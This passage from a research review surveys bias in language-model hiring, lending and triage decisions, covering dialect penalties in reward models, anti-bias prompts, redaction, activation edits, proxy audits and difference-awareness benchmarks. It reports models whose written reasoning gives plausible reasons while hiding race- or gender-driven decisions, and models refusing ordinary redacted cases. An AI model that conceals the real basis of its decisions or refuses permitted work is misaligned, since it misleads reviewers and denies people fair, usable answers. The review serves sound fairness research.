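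In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this bias. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate them into African American Language, their term for the dialect. The reward models picked the better answer about 78% of the time in the original texts and 74% in the translations. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the original prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

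All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores, and preferred a standard English reply even when the prompt was in dialect. Clumsy translation may explain some of this, since people rated the naturalness of one translation method at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 texts that people wrote in dialect, paired with human translations into standard English, nine reward models favoured the dialect and six favoured standard English. That test was limited because the texts were mostly tweets and had no prompts for the models to judge them against. The loss of accuracy is also hard to separate from translation errors, because the researchers measured it only on machine-translated text.

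Mire and colleagues did not train language models on these rewards, so the effect on later judgements about people is unknown. A reward model that gives lower scores to answers in dialect would mainly train a language model not to write in dialect. It is unclear whether the language model would also rate applicants lower for writing in it. Some dialect speakers may even prefer replies in standard English. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that didn't.

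## Instructions, blinding and edits to a model's activations

An employer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it. For each decision, though, the employer can instruct the model to disregard race and sex, or remove that information from the case. Anyone who has the model's weights can also edit its activations while it processes the case.

### Early success with anti-bias instructions

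Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Claude 2.0 paragraph-long cases covering 70 decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or parole. They varied the person's age, race and gender, and measured each answer as a logit:

logit = log [P(yes) ÷ P(no)]

A group's discrimination score is the model's average logit for answering "yes" about that group minus its average logit for a 60-year-old White man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Without an anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-White people and disfavoured people over 60.

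Two short additions to the prompt removed most of this. One said that discrimination was illegal. The other said that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the full profile, and asked the model to decide as if it had seen a redacted version. The average score fell to about 0.15, which is equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions had not made the model give everyone the same answer.

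Christian and Mazor found flaws in the cases when they reused them for a later study. In two scenarios, "yes" was bad for the person, such as when the question was whether to suspend their account. The wording also varied between groups. One text called a 60-year-old military recruit "elderly" if she was a White woman and "young" if the recruit was White and non-binary. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from the texts. The improvement is harder to explain by these flaws, because the texts were the same with and without the instruction.

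### What realistic details change

Karvonen and Marks tested four anti-bias instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, on more than 100 real CVs for IT jobs. In a simple test, the gaps in interview rates between groups were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then rose to as much as 12 points despite the anti-bias instructions, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the diversity passages from the description of Meta's culture made little difference.

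The gap grew partly because Mistral Small 24B accepted fewer candidates when the test included realistic details. It accepted 87% in the simple test, which left little room for a gap, and 40% with the details. The same difference in logits changes the acceptance rate about twice as much at 40% as at 87%, so the lower rate alone would have widened the gap from 2 points to roughly 4. The gap grew to 11 points, so the details also seem to have strengthened the bias.

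The effect was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6–9 points when they read Meta's description and answered only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to give a brief reason first, then returned when the prompt also required a highly selective choice. However, in Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models, which used real job postings, no model's racial gap was much above 3 points. Even so, an employer can't assume that an instruction that worked with one prompt will work with another.

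Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none when they examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Given the same military IT specialist's CV under two names, the model accepted Tamika Williams, saying her skills were transferable, and rejected Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at a modern tech company. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

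### Other instructions that failed

Rewording the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared several prompts on sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model had to say which occupation the pronoun referred to. The table shows how much its choice depended on whether the pronoun was male or female, averaged over 40 occupations.

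| Prompt for Llama 3 8B | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 |
| Explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 |
| Ask the model to answer again without bias | 29.6 |
| Reason with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 |
| State that most people in each job defy the stereotype | 9.3 |

The placeholder method worked well here, but in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.93–0.95 with the original pattern. The gaps in those models may have shrunk, since a correlation does not measure their size. Even so, Sivakumar and colleagues found no prompt that worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. It would also be odd for an employer to state false facts about who does which job.

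In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), neither a fairness statement nor a request for reasons reliably reduced gender bias in hiring. Asking for reasons also lowered the hiring rate by 15–40%. The study is weak evidence about current systems because it used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Its measure of bias is also based on p-values, which reflect the strength of the evidence for a difference but not the size of the difference.

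Newer models gave a similar result in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate 60 CVs from 1 to 10 under male and female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was 0.14 when the models were told to completely disregard name and gender, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The researchers tried only one instruction, so another might work better.

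Removing the name eliminated nearly the whole gap, but this result was inevitable because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name. Even then, the models gave identical prompts different scores 17% of the time. GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted cases, apparently because the placeholder for the name triggered its safety training, so the result covers only the other four models.

### Asking a model to ignore what it has read

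A model that follows an instruction to ignore race should give the same answer it would give without knowing the person's race. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models do this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They rewrote 65 of the cases from Tamkin and colleagues so that only race, gender and the matching grammar varied, then made a blind version of each that left out both attributes and used "they" as the pronoun. The table shows the average distance, in logits, between a model's answer to the full case and its answer to the blind one.

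| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-bias instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full case, then a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, even though the instructions mostly reduced the average gaps between groups. For example, suppose the blind answer to a loan application has a logit of 0, which means a 50% chance of approval. Without an instruction, the logit is +1 for a Black applicant and −1 for a White one, so each answer is 1 away from the blind one and the gap between them is 2. With an instruction, the logit is +3 for both, which means a 95% chance of approval. The gap falls to 0, but the distance from the blind answer rises to 3. Something like this happened in the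 experiment, where both models became more inclined to say "yes" when told to ignore race and gender.

Someone who wants only equal treatment would welcome the change in the loan example, but a lender would not want its instruction to make the model approve more bad loans. The bias also reversed in some cases, which the averages don't show. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender.

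The distances probably overstate the change in the model's decisions. Moving from 5 to 9 logits raises the chance of "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.99%. Any extra sentence in a prompt can also shift a model's answers, so part of the increase may be unrelated to race or gender.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. A model could redact the case, send it to the copy and use the copy's answer. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool unaided in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%, but a third of GPT-4.1's redacted cases and 78% of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns. When told not to discriminate, the models almost never used the tool.

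The method worked much better when the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a correctly redacted case. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their answers were then closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. An employer could get the same benefit by sending only the redacted case. The tool is more useful when nobody knows in advance what to remove, and it records when a model overrides its blind copy.

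### Why redaction leaves proxies

Redaction guarantees equal treatment only if the removed details were the only clues to the person's group, and real CVs contain many others. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different groups. For example, one version listed Tamil and another Mandarin.

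Models could infer both ethnicity and gender from these details. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the language line alone, but that line revealed nothing about gender. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 once activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

The details also affected decisions. Across 18 models, win rates against an unmarked CV differed by an average of 6.5 points between the most and least favoured groups. Chinese men ranked highest on average, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. When models were asked for a short reason first, the average gap was 7.2 points, but the effect was not consistent across models.

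Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypical details, so these figures do not estimate discrimination against real applicants. Some details might also matter for the job. A robotics club could suggest technical interest, and Mandarin could be useful in Singapore even if the job advert does not ask for it.

College names create the same problem. Deleting "Morehouse" from a CV removes a strong clue to race, but also some information about the applicant's education. An employer could replace the college with the degree subject and grades, but it would still have to check the activities, addresses and writing style for similar clues. Removing everything that correlates with race or gender might leave little of the CV.

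### Moving activations to the midpoint

Researchers edit activations to try to neutralise the group signal while leaving the CV intact. There is evidence that the signal persists inside models even when their decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), Gemma-3-12B made equal mortgage decisions for otherwise identical applicants with Black and White names, yet the difference between the two groups' activations grew through almost all the model's layers. When the researchers added that difference back at a sensitive layer, nearly all the targeted decisions reversed.

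The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and the asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5. The interventions show that the model still contained the information, which fits with Karvonen and Marks's finding that adding company details brought the bias back. But the interventions used 5 to 40 times the normal difference between groups, so an ordinary name might not change a decision.

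Karvonen and Marks' edit works as follows, separately for race and gender:

1. Run cases that signal each of two groups through the model. At each layer, average the activations of each group over all tokens, which gives r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each component by its standard deviation. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along u: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
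4. For every new activation v, at every token and layer, calculate v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u is an activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 4 for White names and 2 for Black names, so the midpoint is 3. Activations at 5 and at 1 both move to 3. The part of each activation at right angles to the direction stays the same. Setting the position to zero instead also worked in two of the models, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

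The edit cut the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from the short synthetic cases of Tamkin and colleagues, then applied them to real CVs with company details, a demanding test of transfer. They cite an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan that removed about half of the racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt template changed.

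In the test that signalled race only through a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges despite the anti-bias instructions. An edit built from other signals of race, such as names, also greatly reduced this gap. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige, although the test covered just four colleges.

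The table shows the edit's effects on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and on the share of candidates the model accepted.

| Model | MMLU | Accepted, simple test | Accepted, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
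| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. Its acceptance rate in the realistic test also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain such a large increase. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points and the edit raised everyone to the level of the most favoured group, the average would rise by only about 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient, as the instructions did in Christian and Mazor's experiment.

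A bias benchmark can also overstate how well a similar edit works. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested removing average-difference directions in five small models, using questions that offer a stereotyped answer, another answer and "unknown". It warns that an edit can change how often a model chooses "unknown", which affects the bias score even if the model's preference between the groups stays the same. Hiring tests that allow only "yes" or "no" avoid this problem.

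### Linear erasure and what it misses

The midpoint edit is related to older methods of concept erasure. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute from the activations, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. LEACE, from 2023, reaches the goal in one calculation:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part linked to the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. After this change the groups have the same average activation, so no linear classifier can predict the group better than a guess based on group sizes. Among edits of this form, LEACE changes the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for an attribute with two values.

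The midpoint edit has no such guarantee. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts its direction away from the line between the two averages, so some difference between the averages can remain. But LEACE was built for models that summarise a text in a single set of activations. It is harder to apply to a chat model, because each token has its own activations and there are usually no labels for which tokens carry information about race.

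Both approaches can miss information that is not stored linearly. Suppose that along some direction, half of Group A is at −1 and half at +1, while everyone in Group B is at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and the midpoint edit has no direction to correct. Yet each person's distance from 0 still identifies their group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes the general point that nonlinear classifiers can still recover an attribute after linear erasure.

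Stronger erasure removes more useful information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) prevent nonlinear classifiers, as well as linear ones, from recovering an attribute, and measure how much useful information is lost. The loss is smaller in more capable models, which separate different kinds of information better. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes an attribute harder to recover when it preserves fewer dimensions of the original data.

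An employer may not need to erase the information completely, because information that a classifier can recover does not necessarily affect the model's decisions. The small gaps after the midpoint edit suggest that most of the bias in those tests depended on the linear signal. But a new prompt could make the model use what remains, just as adding company details brought back bias that instructions had suppressed.

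### Access and unlisted attributes

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models. The companies that run closed models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini could offer such edits, but customers would need a way to check that the edits work on their own prompts.

Both redaction and activation edits also require someone to decide which attributes to correct. An instruction can list every protected characteristic in one sentence, though the model may not follow it reliably. An edit needs example cases for each group, and Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and men and women. Their method would need further directions to cover several ethnic groups. Unless a developer also adds age, a post-trained model that chooses older applicants less often could continue to do so after an edit for race and gender, and the same gap exists for disability.

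## Proxy bias that remains in current language models

Most audits of language models test for proxy bias with cues that should have no effect, such as names. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, instead ask how much a model should rely on a field that may be informative, given the evidence available to it.

### How much weight a field deserves

Wu and Xiao used simulated patients, so that they could control what each field predicts:

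1. A program generates patients described by twelve numbers. Eight always affect how urgently a patient needs treatment. The other four are proxies, which tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The researchers decide whether the proxies also affect need.
2. The prompt shows a model 80 patients with risk scores, then asks which of two new patients to treat first. It never mentions the groups.
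3. The researchers switch one patient's proxies between the values that patient would have in each group, and change nothing else.
4. They fit a Bayesian linear regression to the same 80 patients and make the same switch. The change in its choices is the standard.

The measure of reliance is

reliance = P(patient chosen | higher group's proxy values) − P(patient chosen | lower group's proxy values)

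averaged over 99 pairs, each shown in both orders. The table gives it in percentage points as the proxies become more predictive. At the strongest level they account for about a third of the variation in need.

| | Proxies predict nothing | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (the standard) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 22 | 25 | 21 |
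| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

All four models relied heavily on proxies that predicted nothing, and their reliance hardly changed when the proxies became useful. A line fitted through a model's results would have a slope of 1 if the model adjusted as much as the regression. The average slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers vary between runs, and when Wu and Xiao measured it twice more, its slope was 0.28, with a wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.53).

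DeepSeek's reliance looks about right in the last column only because the standard had risen to the model's existing level. Its decisions moved 24 points in the first column and 21 in the last, and an audit that reported only this movement would treat the two results as the same.

The models were also bad at the task overall. When the proxies predicted nothing, they ranked 30–38% of the pairs wrongly, while the regression got 2% wrong. They apparently learned little from the examples about any of the fields, so the result looks more like a tendency to treat higher numbers as more urgent than like prejudice, though this tendency still favours whichever group has the higher numbers. When the prompt gave Sonnet the exact weight of every field in a smaller version of the task, the proxies had no effect, but anyone who knows the weights can calculate the ranking without a language model.

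A hospital also can't count on an accuracy check to find the problem. With two different sets of examples, Sonnet ranked 27% and 26% of the same pairs wrongly, but its reliance on the proxy was +10 points with one set and −8 with the other.

### Fields that look like scales

Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy into four bands to test whether the models treated the proxies as scales. They labelled the bands "level 1" to "level 4" in one version and used arbitrary two-letter codes in the other. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing.

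| Model | Reliance with levels | Reliance with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

Every model relied more on levels than on codes, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Many real fields, such as income bands, credit tiers and area deprivation scores, have an obvious order and are linked to race or class. A lender could replace income bands with codes and see whether its model's decisions change, without retraining the model.

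A field's name also affects how much the models rely on it. With no examples in the prompt, reliance was 7 to 21 points lower when the proxies had social names such as "neighborhood care access" instead of medical ones. The models may have been taking the names literally, since a high "community health index" suggests that a patient needs less help, rather than being cautious about sensitive information. With the 80 examples added, Sonnet's reliance on the socially named fields rose back to 19 points.

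Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real records of diabetes patients leaving US hospitals, asking it to choose whom to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and source of admission, two fields whose values have no natural order. Replacing these values with ones typical of the other race moved the model's choices by only 0.2 points. This is limited evidence against proxy bias, because the replacement changed either field for only 379 of the 1,200 patients and rarely moved anyone into or out of the Medicaid or self-pay category.

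In another test, the researchers changed every patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid and made Medicaid predictive enough to justify a shift of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3. So a model can give far too much weight even to a field without an obvious order. Unlike a two-letter code, though, "Medicaid" is also a clue to a patient's income.

The simulation can't show how much proxy bias exists in real hospitals. Its proxies all rise in the same group, whereas in real records some may rise and others fall, which would partly cancel their effects. The test on real records covered one model and one dataset. Wu and Xiao did not give the task to people, who may read scales the same way.

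### Groups that are implied but not named

Two separate benchmarks called ImplicitBBQ test whether models stereotype people when the text implies their group without stating it. Both adapt the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which asks questions such as which of two people committed a crime. In half the questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should decline to choose.

In *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, Wagh and Srivastava (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite about 32,600 questions from the earlier benchmark, replacing group labels with names, clothes or relationships. For example, "a gay man" became "Paul, who attended with his husband". They tested only GPT-4o. With the rewritten questions, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.8% on sexual orientation and from 96.8% to 90.7% on race, but rose by 2.4 points on religion and 1.4 on socioeconomic status.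 On race, it correctly declined to answer 84% of the unanswerable questions, down from 95%.

These figures don't show whether the errors followed stereotypes, since a wrong answer can also contradict one. Some rewrites also removed the signal. One replaced a man and a woman with Taylor and Morgan, so part of the 4-point fall on gender probably isn't due to gender bias.

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, avoided names and used habits or appearance, such as "Person A prays namaz". They asked 110 people which group each cue suggested and kept the 60 of 140 cues on which people largely agreed. None of the cues for race passed. Their bias score for unanswerable questions is

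share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

so it is 0 if a model always declines or if its answers are evenly split.

| Model | Declined, group named | Declined, group implied | Bias, group named | Bias, group implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
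| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Judging by the open models' averages, roughly 70% of their answers fitted the stereotype whether the text named the group or implied it, but they answered more often when it was implied. They seem to have learned to decline when a question contains a word like "Muslim", while still associating the group with the stereotype. The three closed models also declined less often when the group was implied, but their answers leaned towards stereotypes much less. When the added sentence gave an irrelevant detail, such as owning a blue pen, the open models declined at least 93% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the answers.

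Bias in the open models was worst for caste, at 0.60, followed by socioeconomic status, at 0.43. An instruction to be fair reduced the overall average from 0.31 to 0.13, and five worked examples reduced it to 0.06. Caste bias was still 0.23. The examples came from the benchmark, so the models may have learned mainly that its questions often have no answer.

### Names and dialects in the same audit

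*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested names and dialect on the same 19 models. In the name test, models read short introductions such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home" and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. In the dialect test, they judged matched texts in African American and Standard American English. The table shows the average percentage-point difference in "yes" answers.

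| Judgement | Black rather than White name | African American rather than Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable and speakers of the dialect as less hireable. An employer that tested only names would conclude that its model slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the most visible kind of bias. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because it included no models from before post-training.

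The name effects are mostly small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group, 116 showed a statistically significant difference. The dialect effects are much larger, but some may reflect the style of the text, as in the earlier dialect tests. The gaps in hireability and self-discipline are better evidence of bias against the writer.

The dialect test also put ten texts in each prompt, usually a mixture of both dialects. Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison widened dialect gaps, so the gaps in this test might be smaller with one text per prompt.

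### Choosing between two people

Asking models to choose between two people can also create a gender gap that is hard to see when they rate each person separately. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested 20 models on choices between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. When being chosen was good for the person, as with a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. The figure was 54.1% when the gender field was removed and only the names indicated gender. When being chosen was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time.

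The order of the candidates affected the models' choices about as much as gender did. In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the candidate presented first 57.2% of the time. An employer can cancel this effect by running each comparison in both orders.

An earlier study by Rozado covered 22 models and 70 professions. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, nearly all the models preferred CVs with female names. The models were choosing between pairs of CVs, and Rozado reports that their ratings were much closer to parity when they assessed each CV separately.

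The two results are compatible because a forced choice shows how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. Suppose a model would rate two equally qualified candidates 80.1 and 80.0 because of a slight preference for one gender. If it rates them separately in whole numbers, both get 80, but if it has to choose between them, it picks the same one every time.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on CVs for jobs in Sydney. When the models had to pick a winner, they selected ethnic minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths guideline. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. When the models scored CVs from 0 to 100, any shared ethnic effect was smaller than 0.13 points.

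Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio an artefact of the test, which is right for an audit of how a model scores people. But an employer who asks a model to choose between near-equal candidates for one vacancy would be using the same forced choice on real applicants. Scoring them separately and settling ties by lottery or with further evidence would be safer.

### The forms that persist

Four forms of proxy bias remain in the language models tested, and a standard audit that changes only the name on one application at a time could miss most of them.

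| Form | Why an audit could miss it | A test that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or combined cues | The audit varies one strong cue | Vary hobbies, affiliations and dialect, alone and together |
| Fields that look like scales | The field also carries real information | Compare reliance with a regression, then replace levels with codes |
| Comparative judgements | The audit rates people one at a time | Use the employer's own format, in both orders, with and without ties |
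| Gaps that favour the other group | The audit looks for harm to one group only | Test both directions, for every output the employer uses |

Models differ most when cues are weak. Chen and Xiao gave all their CVs the same language line and varied only the text about community work and interests. All nine models identified the intended ethnic background every time when the cues were obvious, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faintest. Tan and colleagues found that languages were the main clue to ethnicity in a CV, but removing them is therefore not enough to hide it. However, recognising a background does not necessarily change a model's decision, since Chen and Xiao found only tiny differences in scores.

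Gaps that favour Black or female applicants appear in several audits, including Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models and Karvonen and Marks's college test. But the direction of the gap can depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate each person's salary. Every model's average estimate was 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions, whether the model was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

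Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives like "empathetic". When the versions differed only in name, title and pronouns, three of four models still gave higher estimates for men when playing an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did when playing a senior expert.

GPT-4o mini offered women interviews slightly more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. In the study by Keita and colleagues, however, it estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions when given the role of an ordinary recruiter. An employer that corrected only its interview decisions could leave the salary gap in place.

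## When correcting one kind of error causes the other

Instructing or training a model to treat groups alike can also make it wrong about cases where the groups differ, such as the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced images of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis that nobody had asked for, and Google suspended its image generator. Language models make similar mistakes in text.

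### Facts about groups

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four cover facts about the religions of different countries, who works in which occupations, US discrimination law, and which religious groups could claim asylum. The other four cover value judgments, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The right answer picks out one group in half the questions and treats both groups alike in the rest. One legal question asks which headgear a shop with a no-headgear rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religion.

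The benchmarks have two scores:

- difference awareness = difference questions answered correctly ÷ all difference questions
- contextual awareness = difference questions answered correctly ÷ (the same number + equal-treatment questions on which the model picked a group)

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group in 300 of 1,000 equal-treatment questions. It scores 0.6 on the first measure and 0.67 (600 ÷ 900) on the second. If an instruction then halves how often the model picks a group on both kinds of question, the first score falls to 0.3, but the second stays at 0.67 (300 ÷ 450).

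Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four instructions meant to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the value questions. On the factual questions, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither sex was. One of the four instructions, the one about a technical quirk, had removed most of the measured discrimination in Tamkin and colleagues' loan and hiring cases, so the same instruction can make decisions fairer and factual answers worse. The asylum questions were an exception to this decline, possibly because a model instructed to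 be unbiased grants one group's claim instead of denying both.

Telling the models that fairness does not always mean equal treatment raised their difference awareness on the value questions, but they also picked a group more often when they shouldn't have.

This evidence concerns the effect of instructions, not training. Instruction tuning raised both scores in five models with an available base version, so ordinary post-training did not cause the problem in those models. The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. According to *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the factual questions about occupations ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 across 22 combinations of prompts.

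Part of the conflict between accuracy and fairness comes from how researchers define fairness. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, measure fairness partly by how evenly a model's answers are spread across groups. They prove that if a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and each question has *k* options, then

maximum evenness = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

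With two options, a model that is right half the time can reach an evenness of 1, but one that is right 90% of the time can't exceed 0.47. This limit applies only if accuracy and evenness are measured on the same questions. A model can correctly identify which group has the highest crime rate without using that statistic to guess which of four shoppers stole something. Huang and colleagues therefore use separate questions to measure accuracy and evenness.

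### Teaching models when groups differ

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve difference awareness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a question called for different treatment and then answer it. This two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

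The models often got the first step wrong, though. Llama 3 8B chose different treatment for at least 98.9% of the questions in every benchmark, although only half called for it. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 97% of the questions on affirmative action but 11% of those on cultural appropriation. The higher scores may partly come from picking a group whether or not the question called for it, which the difference awareness score doesn't penalise. The study also used only the value questions, so someone who opposes affirmative action would reject some of the "correct" answers without making any factual mistake.

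In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to say whether a question requires recognising a difference between groups, and to explain why. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%, counting unusable replies as wrong. All of the gain came from questions where groups should be treated alike, on which accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. On questions that require recognising a difference, it went from 65.9% to 65.2%. However, the original model had given no usable reply to 27% of all questions, and the paper's figures imply that it was right on about 92% of the difference questions it did answer. The training therefore mostly taught the model when to treat groups alike, and made it somewhat worse at recognising real differences.

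The training also made some explanations more harmful. In the paper's example, the original model wrongly answers that a Catholic diocese may not favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The trained model answers correctly but adds that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Further training on safer explanations cut such cases by 73%. According to the paper, however, the researchers found these cases among the test questions, so the model had already been trained on corrections for some of them.

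A better test used 280 open-ended queries about medicine, law, policy and education. The share of replies that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. If no refusal counted as appropriate, about half the improvement came from the drop in refusals.

### Accuracy and refusals for different users

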